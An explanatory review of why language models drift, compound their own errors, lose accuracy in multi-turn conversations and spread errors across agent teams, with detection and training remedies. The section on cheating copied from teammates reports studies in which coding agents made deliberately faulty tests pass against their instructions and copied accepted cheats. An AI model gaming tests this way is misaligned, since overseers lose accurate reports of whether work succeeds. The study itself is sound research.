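An agent that books a bad flight may have planned the wrong steps, lacked some fact, or slipped while carrying out a good plan. Sinha and colleagues wanted to test only the carrying out, which they call execution, so they gave the model everything else. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. On each turn, the user names one or more of the words, and the model must look up their numbers and add them to a running total:

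$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \sum_{i=1}^{K} D[k_{t,i}]$$

Here $S_t$ is the total after turn *t*, *K* is the number of words in that turn, and $D[k_{t,i}]$ is the number for the *i*-th word. If the total is 40 and the next word is worth −12, the correct reply is 28. A turn counts as correct if the model changes the total by the right amount, even when the total was already wrong, so one mistake doesn't automatically make every later turn count as wrong.

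With one word per turn and no written reasoning, all but the smallest of the open models tested were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half its runs. Models were also almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or add two of them. The errors came from keeping a running total while doing both.

Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, either because the context grew longer or because it contained the model's own errors. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the artificial replies contain no errors, any decline since the first turn must come from length. The length is the same whatever the share of errors, so any further decline as that share rises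 must come from the errors.

Accuracy fell both as the task got longer and as the history contained more errors, but only the effect of length shrank with model size. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but still got worse as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the ability that lets a model learn from examples in its prompt also makes it continue a pattern of wrong totals.

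Self-conditioning needs a first error to set it off, so it affects only how much of the work after that error is usable. (The "illusion" in the paper's title is that a small gain in accuracy per step looks unimportant, although going from 99 to 99.9 per cent lets a model work about ten times as long, on average, before its first mistake.)

### Reasoning, self-checks and shorter histories

When Sinha and colleagues switched on reasoning in the Qwen3 models, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. They offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations, and the software removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons about each turn afresh. The written reasoning did not mention the earlier answers, which suggests that the models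 ignored the errors rather than noticing them.

Hiding the errors also worked for models without reasoning. Gemma3 12B did better as it was shown fewer recent turns. This works for a running total, where the model needs only the latest figure from earlier turns, but it would fail in a task where an instruction from turn 3 still matters at turn 80.

Asking the Gemma3 models to check their previous total before each new step helped at first, but the checks filled up the context and accuracy then collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved with the same instruction, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the check itself.

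Reasoning does not protect models in every task. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks with failed attempts in the context. Performance dropped by 10 to 20 per cent, and the errors in the new attempts were similar in structure to the old ones. The effect remained when the model received outside feedback, and even when it had correctly judged the earlier attempt to be wrong. A failed attempt at the same problem is probably harder to ignore than an old total, since it looks like useful work.

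Agents built on small models can get stuck in a similar way. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), such agents often repeated a command that had just failed. They were about twice as likely to repeat it if the error message quoted the command, as Python's messages do by default. Further failures of the same command strengthened the effect, and telling the model not to repeat itself didn't help.

It is less clear how much of this happens in ordinary work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks with more realistic tasks, and judged that something like self-conditioning was involved in about 20 per cent of the failures on GAIA, 33 per cent on WebShop and 48 per cent on ALFWorld. But nobody had planted errors in these runs, so the agents may instead have repeated mistakes because they couldn't solve the problem.

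### Wrong results carried forward in data analysis

A model can also do every later step correctly and still be wrong because it started from a wrong figure. Sinha and colleagues' scoring deliberately leaves out such inherited errors. In *LongDS-Bench*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) counted them in 68 data-analysis tasks built from notebooks on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. Each task is a session of about 33 requests, with the code and its results kept in memory throughout. A request may change a definition for good, change it for one question only, or return to an earlier version. In an analysis of Netflix's markets, for example, request 24 uses the leading markets from request 23 but their scores as of request 12, before a penalty was applied.

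The best of five models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 48 per cent of the requests correctly, and the weakest, DeepSeek V4 Pro, answered 32 per cent. Average accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first tenth of a task and the last. Accumulated errors can't explain all of this drop, because sessions open with the easiest kind of request, and accuracy was also lower on requests that combined more earlier results or restored an old version.

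Xu and colleagues had OpenAI's coding agent Codex sort the wrong answers by type of error, and people audited a sample. Errors specific to long tasks ranged from 52 per cent of failures for GPT-5.4 to 69 per cent for Kimi K2.6. The largest group of these was cascade errors, in which the model handled the current request properly but used a wrong result from an earlier one. Picking the wrong version of a definition or result was also common, while simple forgetting was rarer.

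Models also did less work per request as a session went on, taking an average of 4.3 fewer steps late in a task than early on. Xu and colleagues think this leaves old errors undiscovered.

Xu and colleagues then cleared the code's memory once during each task, so that the model had to rebuild its results from the conversation. On the later requests, the model did slightly better in tasks where it had been doing badly or moderately well, and considerably worse where it had been doing well. They conclude that a reset removes bad results along with good ones. That is plausible, but chance would produce some of the same pattern, since a task that went badly through bad luck tends to go better on a second run.

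### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Some errors start when a model guesses something the user hasn't said yet. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces that a simulated user revealed one turn at a time. One of the originals is a school mathematics problem that asks how long Jay will take to have 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and later messages give the target and the rates of making and melting.

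The researchers ran 15 models on six kinds of task, from writing code and database queries to summarising documents, with ten runs for each instruction. Average performance was 39 per cent lower when the instructions came in pieces over several messages. The models kept about 95 per cent of their original performance when they got all the pieces as a list in one message, so rewording was not the cause. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, splitting an instruction in two was enough to lower performance.

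Laban and colleagues wanted to know whether the models had lost ability or reliability. For the scores *S* from repeated runs of one instruction, they defined

$$\text{aptitude} = P_{90}(S), \qquad \text{unreliability} = P_{90}(S) - P_{10}(S)$$

where $P_{90}$ is the score that only the best tenth of runs exceed and $P_{10}$ the score that only the worst tenth fall below. If a model drops from 90 to 60 on every run, it has lost aptitude. If some runs still score 90 and others now score 20, it has lost reliability. On average, aptitude fell by 16 per cent and unreliability rose by 112 per cent, with a gap of about 50 points between good and bad runs of the same instruction.

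The result is less clear-cut than it sounds, because four of the six tasks are pass or fail. If a model's chance of success on such a task falls from 100 to 60 per cent, ten runs will almost always include at least two passes and usually at least two failures, so aptitude stays at 100 and unreliability jumps to about 100. The measure would record a loss of reliability whatever had lowered the chance of success. The result does establish that the models could usually still solve the task on a good run.

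Even with the temperature set to zero for both the model and the simulated user, unreliability in the split conversations was still about 30 points. Small early differences, including those from rounding, can grow over several turns.

Laban and colleagues read the conversations and found that models often proposed a full solution too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on that solution when new information arrived. In the snowball problem, a model that has been given the production rate and the target, but not the melting rate, might answer three hours. The correct answer is five, because 8 of the 20 snowballs melt each hour. To reach it, the model must drop its first answer and start again, but that answer is now part of the context and looks settled. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did about as badly as the other models. Their replies were a third longer on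 average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

### Misread intent or misleading replies

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, disagree about the cause. They argue that an early guess is reasonable for a model trained to be helpful, and that the real problem is a misreading of what the user wants. For instance, a model may take a user's next fragment as approval of its last answer when the user meant to correct it. They write the chance of a response *R* in context *C* as a sum over the user's possible intents *I*:

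$$P(R \mid C) = \sum_I P(R \mid I)\, P(I \mid C)$$

The first factor is the model's ability to do a clearly stated task, and the second is its ability to work out which task the user has in mind. In this account, only the second gets worse in conversation.

To test this, they added a mediator, a model that reads the whole conversation and rewrites it as one complete instruction for the model doing the task. They used four of the original six tasks and revealed the pieces in a logical order. The table gives average scores.

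| Model | Complete instruction | In pieces | In pieces, with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

GPT-4o mini's score rose only from 53.6 to 56.5 with a tool that stored facts from the conversation and retrieved them later, so forgetting explains little of the loss.

The mediator's success doesn't settle the dispute, though, because the mediator both clarifies the request and keeps the earlier wrong answers away from the model that does the task. One of the rewriting rules that Liu and colleagues' system learned is to use only details from the user and ignore the AI's responses. We would therefore expect an improvement under either explanation. Liu and colleagues also argue that the context lacks the necessary information, but this applies only to the early turns, since the simulated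 user has revealed everything by the end.

A better test would change the user's messages and the model's replies separately. If the model misread the user's intent, restating the full task should restore performance even if the old replies stay in the context. If the replies themselves are the cause, deleting them should restore performance without any change to the user's fragments.

Laban and colleagues had already run a test similar to the first. At the end of some conversations, the user restated every piece in one message and the model tried again.

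| Model | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn | One piece per turn, then restated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 |

Restating the whole task in the last message recovered about half of the loss, so missing information can't explain the other half. The earlier replies are the most likely cause, although the longer context could also have contributed.

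In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the second test on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged", kept the user messages the same and had the model answer the last one again. Across 2,973 conversations, scores rose by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a subset, they also tested neutral replies as long as the originals. Scores there rose by about 0.07 with either replacement, so the gain did not come from shortening the history.

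Deleting a reply may remove useful work as well as a bad guess, so a small average effect can hide large gains and losses. Li and colleagues therefore took 237 conversations in which splitting the instruction had clearly lowered the score, and replaced one reply at a time. Most replacements changed nothing, but in 64 per cent of the conversations at least one helped. That figure overstates the benefit of editing, because each conversation had about six chances to improve and any rerun can succeed by luck. In a control run on one of the five models, editing still brought larger gains than replaying the conversations unedited.

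A model's own replies can decide the outcome of a conversation. Deleting them all helps little on average, and restating the task seems to help more, but the two tests used mostly different models and conversations. Applying both changes to the same conversations, separately and together, would show how much of the loss each explanation accounts for.

Newer models still perform worse in conversation, but the drop is smaller. Laban's team retested models from GPT-5 onward and found that the average drop had shrunk from 39 to 33 per cent, with some models losing only 10 to 20 per cent on Python tasks, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (February 2026). Further training can also reduce the drop. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a November benchmark of agents that use tools, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7 per cent on opening requests and 68.6 per cent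 on the second follow-up. That decline may be partly an artefact, because the judge did not see the results of earlier tool calls and could have mistaken information reused from them for invention.

### Errors passed between agents

In a team of agents, one agent's output becomes part of another's context. Suppose that in the earlier trip example, one agent adds up the costs wrongly and tells a second agent only how much money remains. The second agent then books the boat tour. It can't notice the error because it never sees the three costs that were added. A single model that wrote the whole plan would at least have had them in its context.

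How far such errors spread depends on which agents read each other's work and which agents check it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a final step combines their outputs without checking them. In a centralised team, a coordinator directs the other agents and reviews their work. In a decentralised team, the agents debate as equals. A hybrid team has a coordinator but also allows some direct contact between the other agents. The table shows average success rates, in per cent, on two of the six benchmarks, financial analysis and planning in the game Minecraft.

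| Structure | Financial analysis | Minecraft planning |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 34.9 | 56.8 |
| Independent | about 55 | 17.0 |
| Centralised | 63.1 | 28.2 |
| Decentralised | 60.9 | 33.2 |
| Hybrid | 60.4 | 34.6 |

The paper's most striking claim is that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times. These numbers are not error rates. A single agent failed at 43 per cent of the Minecraft tasks, so 17 times as many failures would be impossible. Kim and colleagues estimated the factors from the text the agents produced while working, as a measure of the extra work that poor coordination causes. They also compared actual failure rates,

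$$A_{\text{task}} = \frac{\text{failure rate of the team}}{\text{failure rate of a single agent}}$$

and this ratio was only about 1.1 to 1.3. It varied a lot by task. From the figures in the table, it is 1.9 for independent teams and 1.7 for centralised ones in Minecraft, while in financial analysis a centralised team had 0.57 times as many failures as a single agent.

Some of the extra failures have causes other than errors passing between agents. Agents in an independent team never read each other's work, so one agent's mistake can reach the final output without spreading to another agent. In Minecraft, the teams split a task with three short steps into separate assignments and used up their budget on messages.

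*From Spark to Fire* (2026) models the spread itself, in much the same way as epidemiologists model a disease. Let **s**(*t*) list how likely each agent is to hold a given error at step *t*, and let the matrix *A* record which agents read which. While the error is still rare,

$$\mathbf{s}(t+1) \approx \big((1-\delta)I + \beta A\big)\,\mathbf{s}(t)$$

where β is how readily the error passes along a link, δ is how readily an agent drops it, and *I* is the identity matrix. The error grows if $\beta\rho(A) > \delta$, where ρ(*A*), the largest eigenvalue of *A*, measures how well connected the team is. If ten agents all read one another, ρ is 9. If nine agents exchange messages only with a central one, it is 3, so agents could correct errors at a third of the rate and still contain them.

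In the measured teams, however, errors also spread quickly through a central agent. That seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, who found that a coordinator limits the spread of errors. The results may differ because of whether the central agent checks the work it receives. Checking can stop an error before other agents read it, but an agent that only relays work can pass one error to the whole team.

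### Cheating copied from teammates

Agents can pick up behavior as well as false statements from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied teams of coding agents in 17 experiments, most of which used GPT-5.6 Luna. Each programming problem came with a test that expected a wrong value, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code just to satisfy particular tests, and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

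This is drift in conduct rather than the spread of a factual error. The agent stops following a rule that is still in its instructions, but it can copy the cheat without accepting any false claim. The shared record is also accurate when it lists a teammate's cheat as accepted.

Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. In teams, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those who had seen only honest work. That comparison probably exaggerates the influence of teammates, because agents tend to cheat on the same problems. When Vaid planted the cheats in a controlled version, one accepted cheat in the record raised the rate from 44 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Luna's starting rate was high because the team instructions included a statement that the system accepts code that passes the visible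 tests. In a separate experiment, that statement alone led 30 of 68 solitary agents to cheat.

Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when a line in the record stated that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, which suggests that agents treated acceptance as permission. But the record also shows agents a method that works, even when the cheat was rejected. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

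Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three further rounds, but only to 12 per cent when honest agents posted warnings. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

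Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. But it was the only Anthropic model in the study, and Vaid cites another experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

How often agents copied earlier conduct depended heavily on what stayed in the context. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent.

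## Detecting and correcting instability

Most methods for detecting or correcting instability work on one kind of failure and miss others, and some make a model more consistent without making it more accurate. For example, starting a fresh conversation can free a model from its earlier errors, but it won't help with an error the model makes every time.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's repeated answers to a question differ in meaning. Software groups the answers, putting two together if each implies the other. If $p_c$ is the share of answers in group *c*, the entropy is

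$$SE = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Suppose someone asks a model ten times where a singer was born. It answers Lyon six times, in various wordings, Paris three times and Nice once. The entropy is

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.90$$

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if they named ten different cities. A high value is a sign that the answer may be wrong.

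Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested entropy as a warning of wrong answers on four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using trivia and science questions. The score is the chance that a wrong answer has higher entropy than a right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the model's wrong answers varied, the score was between 0.82 and 0.92. When 15 samples and the model's most probable answer all contained the same mistake, it fell to between 0.36 and 0.54.

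Much of that fall follows from the definition, since answers that all agree have no spread to measure. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability among answers, and a model that has learned a falsehood can put nearly all of it on that falsehood. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answered three times that Masahito Noto plays baseball, when he plays football.

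Models often repeat the same error when asked a question again. Darshan and colleagues drew three answers per question and counted an error as repeated if at least two of them matched. By that fairly loose standard, three models repeated 59 to 77 per cent of their errors, and a fourth repeated 16 to 30 per cent. Tan and colleagues found that errors that varied between answers became much rarer as models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, while errors repeated in every answer stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. If newer models follow the same pattern, any test based on disagreement between answers will miss a growing share of their remaining errors.

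A second model can catch some repeated errors. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B had repeated one. Tan and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations and predicts whether its answer is wrong. On repeated errors the probe scored 0.75 to 0.86, and adding the activations of a second model that read the same answer raised the score to between 0.81 and 0.93. Part of the gain may come from using a more knowledgeable model. When a 72-billion-parameter model checked the answers of a 7-billion-parameter one, the best weighting of the two models' activations gave the smaller model's no weight.

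Semantic entropy is also a poor detector of drift and cascading error, because every sample starts from the same context. If a trip plan already contains the wrong total of 1,770 dollars, ten continuations may all give the same wrong balance of 230 dollars. Chakrabarti's lower scores for later false claims may partly reflect this. The method also takes a lot of compute, since sixteen answers require sixteen runs and form 120 pairs to compare for meaning.

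### A warning signal within one answer

*I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* avoids repeated sampling by looking at the token probabilities of a single answer. At each step *t*, its instability signal adds two numbers:

$$I_t = D_t + \lambda H_t$$

$D_t$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the current and previous next-token distributions. It is 0 if the two are identical and about 0.69 if they have no tokens in common. $H_t$ is the entropy of the current distribution. The researchers set λ to 1 and scored each answer by its highest value of $I_t$.

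One study tested six open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on 1,319 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 7,405 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several passages. A score computed from the model's probabilities was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one 64 to 71 per cent of the time on GSM8K and 57 to 68 per cent on HotpotQA. This is better than chance, and the score takes almost no extra computation if the probabilities are available, but it is not accurate enough to decide whether to trust a particular answer.

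Nearly all the signal's useful information comes from ordinary uncertainty, measured by entropy, so it probably does not measure what its name suggests. In a test with Llama 3.2 1B, the combined score ranked answers correctly 65.7 per cent of the time, entropy alone 65.0 per cent, and the shift between distributions alone only 51.1 per cent. Shuffling the order of the steps before scoring hardly changed the result. The distribution shifts sharply even in a sound answer because successive tokens are usually different words.

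The timing of the peak may be more informative. In 100 answers from the same model, 46 per cent of those with a peak in the first quarter of the text were correct, compared with 14 per cent of those with a peak in the second half. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* suggests that the model has time to recover when instability comes early. However, only 14 answers had a late peak, and two of them were correct.

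On ReClor, a set of multiple-choice logic questions, the signal reversed, and wrong answers scored higher than right ones only 5 per cent of the time. The model answered only 8 of 300 questions correctly, and most of its errors were stable. With so few correct answers, this test is weak evidence of how often the signal reverses.

### Voting

Instead of using disagreement as a warning, a system can take the most common answer. If a model is right 90 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of three votes is right with probability

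$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 0.972$$

The first term is the probability of three correct votes, and the second is the probability of exactly two. Majority voting cuts the error rate from 10 per cent to 2.8 per cent but takes three times as much compute.

Majority voting helps less when a model repeats the same errors across samples. Suppose the model always gives the same wrong answer to 5 per cent of questions, and is right 94.7 per cent of the time on the rest. Its overall accuracy is 90 per cent. Three votes raise it only to 94.2 per cent, and no number of votes can raise it above 95. Voting lowers accuracy on questions where a wrong answer is the most probable one. If the model gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and a single wrong one 60 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right only 35 per cent of the time.

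Taking a majority vote over several sampled answers corrects errors caused by an unlucky sample. It can't undo drift if all the answers come from the same long conversation, and it can give different answers to two wordings of the same question.

### Splitting a task into small steps

Voting is more powerful when a system applies it before an error can spread. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs. The player moves one disk at a time and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20} - 1$, or 1,048,575, moves.

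Each call to GPT-4.1 mini covered one move. The prompt contained a strategy, the last move and the current position of the disks, and the model returned the next move and the new position. The system drew answers until one of them was three votes ahead of every other, then passed only the winning position to the next call. If the model is right with probability *p* and all its wrong votes go to one rival, the chance that every one of *s* steps is right with a winning margin of *k* is

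$$P = \left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right)^{-s}$$

If the model makes an error on one step in a thousand, then without voting it would make about 1,050 errors over the whole puzzle, and its chance of making none is practically zero. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises that chance to 35 per cent, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9 per cent. In the actual run, the system completed the puzzle without an error.

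The formula assumes independent errors, but the errors were not entirely independent. More steps began with two wrong votes than chance would predict, and one step took 18 rounds to decide. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for shorter ones. Meyerson and colleagues therefore discarded replies that were too long or broke the required format, which reduced the number of shared errors.

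This method targets cascading error and drift, since no call sees the earlier replies, but the puzzle suits it unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, each step has one correct answer, and a few numbers describe everything the next step needs. A paragraph of a report has many acceptable versions, so replies would rarely match exactly when votes are counted, and the paragraph may depend on a decision made fifty pages earlier. Someone also has to find the right way to divide the task. The run took more than three million calls to solve a puzzle that a short conventional program can solve, although the aim was to test reliability, not to get the solution.

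Giving each model call more steps quickly becomes impractical. At an error rate of 1 per cent per step and a fixed winning margin, the paper's cost formula implies that using 100 steps per call would cost about 2.7 times as much as using one. Using 1,000 would cost about 23,000 times as much, because a call would almost never get every step right.

### Clean summaries and written records

Most conversations don't divide into a million small steps, but a user can still start again with a summary. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) tested the ideal case, in which the summary is complete. Phi-4 solved 61.2 per cent of mathematics problems when a simulated user revealed them in pieces, and 89.4 per cent when a single fresh prompt listed the same facts.

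That list was complete and contained none of the model's own conclusions. A summary written by the model may omit facts or include its mistaken conclusions. In the trip example, restarting with the 2,000-dollar limit and the three costs gives the model a chance to add them correctly, but restarting with "230 dollars remain" preserves the error. Even an accurate list can work less well than a well-written request. On database queries, Llama 3.2 3B scored 54.5 per cent with the original instructions and 33.2 per cent with the list. Restarting can also discard good work, as Xu and colleagues found when they cleared the memory of data-analysis agents.

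A written record of commitments is less drastic. Software can store an entry such as "limit: 2,000 dollars, set by the user" and insert it into every later context. This helps prevent drift, as well as contradictions between sessions that otherwise share no information. The record takes up some of the context and has to be kept up to date. The model may still ignore an entry, and a wrong entry will mislead it in every session that includes the entry, so it is important to control what gets into the record.

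### The Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents used it to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when *n* is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), the work took 11 days and about six billion tokens of output. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems.

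Even if only one in a thousand of those theorems contained an error, about 30 would be wrong. Lean prevents this by rejecting faulty proofs before any agent can build on them. Repeated failures use up time and tokens but don't make the finished proof unsound.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline with excerpts from the agents' reasoning, describes how one agent planned a proof around a false claim about the coefficients of certain functions, then dropped the plan when another agent pointed out the error. In another case, an agent estimated that a lemma would take days, although its proof depended on a result that was expected to take months. Agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and these checks caught several false statements early.

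A strict verifier was not enough. The first attempts also produced Lean code, but Anthropic reports that the agents soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after it moved to Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, describes this platform as built around a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent could look up which statements still needed a proof instead of relying on its context. Prove2Me also made checking faster and earlier results easier to find, so the project's success doesn't show how much the tree alone contributed.

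*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a later experiment in which 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me. They used a more general record, an ordinary database, to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work. They also had a newer model and a head start of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas already proved in the first project.

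Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what people intended. For the final theorem, a separate program confirmed that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs. The intermediate theorems did not need this check, because misunderstanding one does no harm if Lean still accepts the final proof. Few tasks outside mathematics and programming have a goal that exact. For example, a program can check that the costs of a trip for eight friends add up, but not whether they will enjoy it.

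### Training a model to handle conversations

A model can also learn to avoid some failures, which avoids the need for extra checks at every use. Chen and colleagues trained five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to handle instructions that arrive in pieces. In the first of two training stages, the model imitates conversations in which the assistant waits or asks for missing facts, and answers only when it has them all.

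In the second stage, the model acts as its own teacher. A frozen copy of the original receives all the facts in one prompt, while the copy in training receives them over several turns and writes its own replies along the way. Training then reduces the difference between their probabilities for the tokens of the final answer:

$$L = \frac{1}{|Y|} \sum_{t \in Y} D_{\mathrm{JS}}\big(p_t^{\text{teacher}},\, p_t^{\text{student}}\big)$$

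where *Y* is the set of positions in the answer and $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is again the Jensen–Shannon divergence. No stronger model is needed, because the original already does well when it sees everything at once. The table gives the percentage of mathematics problems solved.

| Model | One prompt, before | In pieces, before | In pieces, after | One prompt, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2 | 39.2 | 60.4 | 52.6 |
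| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 44.7 | 71.7 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0 | 58.9 | 78.7 | 82.6 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2 | 54.4 | 77.1 | 77.8 |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4 | 61.2 | 82.4 | 88.0 |

After training, the models reached 92 to 100 per cent of their original single-prompt performance when the user revealed the facts in pieces. Training lowered the smallest model's score on single prompts by 7.6 points. The comparison slightly favours conversations, because a model could try again after a wrong answer while the user still had facts to reveal.

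Training on the model's own replies helped much more than training on prewritten ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.6 per cent after the first stage alone, 60.0 per cent when the second stage used prewritten replies, and 71.7 per cent when it used the model's own. This fits the idea behind DAgger, that a learner needs practice in the situations its own actions create. Telling the models to wait for all the facts was unreliable, lowering Llama 3.1 8B's score from 44.7 to 31.3 per cent but raising Phi-4's from 61.2 to 67.9 per cent.

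The method addresses early guesses and the errors that follow from them, not arguments with a user or repeated editing. Its main test used about 100 problems and a cooperative user. The trained models needed 45 to 201 more examples to adapt to each of two other tasks, writing database queries and calling software tools.

### Training for the same answer across rewordings

A more general form of consistency training penalises a model for answering two versions of a question differently. If *x* and *x′* are two wordings with the same meaning, training can minimise

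$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{JS}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x),\, p(\cdot \mid x')\big)$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ rewards good answers and λ sets the weight on agreement. This addresses contradictions between wordings directly. It requires reliable rewordings, since a version that accidentally changes the correct answer teaches the model to ignore a real difference.

The second term is satisfied equally by two right answers and by the same wrong answer twice. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.7 under one wording and 0.2 under another, and gives the rest to a single wrong answer. If it always picks the more probable answer, it is right once and wrong once. If training pulls both probabilities to their average, 0.45, the model will be wrong both times. Its answers now agree, but its accuracy has fallen from a half to zero, and rewording the question no longer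 reveals the problem.

*Found in Conversation* reduces this danger by keeping the teacher fixed, so the model moves towards the answers it gives under the better conditions. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that if the teacher is consistently wrong about a problem, the student can learn that error.

Training for consistency can also make a model unresponsive to correction. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. When users object, it abandons 15 of its correct answers and fixes 12 of its 30 errors, which leaves 67 correct. A model trained never to change its answers would score higher on this test because it would keep all 70, but users could not correct any of its errors.

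Chen and colleagues ran a small test of whether training had stopped Llama 3.1 8B from accepting corrections. In 200 conversations on 20 problems, a simulated user gave false values and later corrected them. The trained model solved 69.5 per cent, compared with 71.0 per cent when the user made no mistakes, so it still accepted corrections. However, the user was the only source of those values, and every correction was true. A fuller test would also include false corrections and objections that give no reason, and training needs the same mixture for a model to learn when to change its answer.

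## Whether statistical text generation makes instability unavoidable

No method yet makes a language model both stable and accurate on everything people ask of it. The methods may be immature, or drawing text from a probability distribution may make that combination impossible. Stability alone is possible, since a model that gave "I don't know" a probability of 1 after every question would never drift or contradict itself. The dispute is about models that answer a wide range of questions, and it often conflates three claims: that some error is inevitable, that error must grow with the length of the text, and that next-token prediction is the cause.

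### The argument from architecture

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, make the strongest case that instability comes from the design of language models. They describe text generation as a random walk on a graph of tokens, linked by probabilities learned from text. Because these probabilities reflect how language usually continues, the walk favours a true sentence over a false one only where truth and common usage coincide. A model may reliably repeat a claim because walks tend to stay among common phrasings, but in their view this doesn't amount to believing it. The model has no way to test or withdraw a claim, so "contradictions do not undermine its epistemic integrity". Larger models estimate the probabilities better but generate text by the same process.

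This argument's weakness is that a walk on the graph describes how the model outputs text but not how the network computes the probabilities. A program that adds numbers correctly and prints the digits one at a time, each with a probability of 1, also fits that description. Whether truth influences a model's probabilities is therefore an empirical question. Training that rewards correct answers makes the probabilities depend on correctness, at least where a program can check the answer. Quattrociocchi and colleagues object that rewards only adjust statistical tendencies and give the model no goals of its own. They may be right that the model has no goals, but it needs only statistical tendencies to give stable answers.

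They also hold that Epistemia, their term for the condition in which plausible wording replaces evaluation, persists even when a system is accurate. An argument that applies equally to an accurate and consistent model can't show that models must be unstable.

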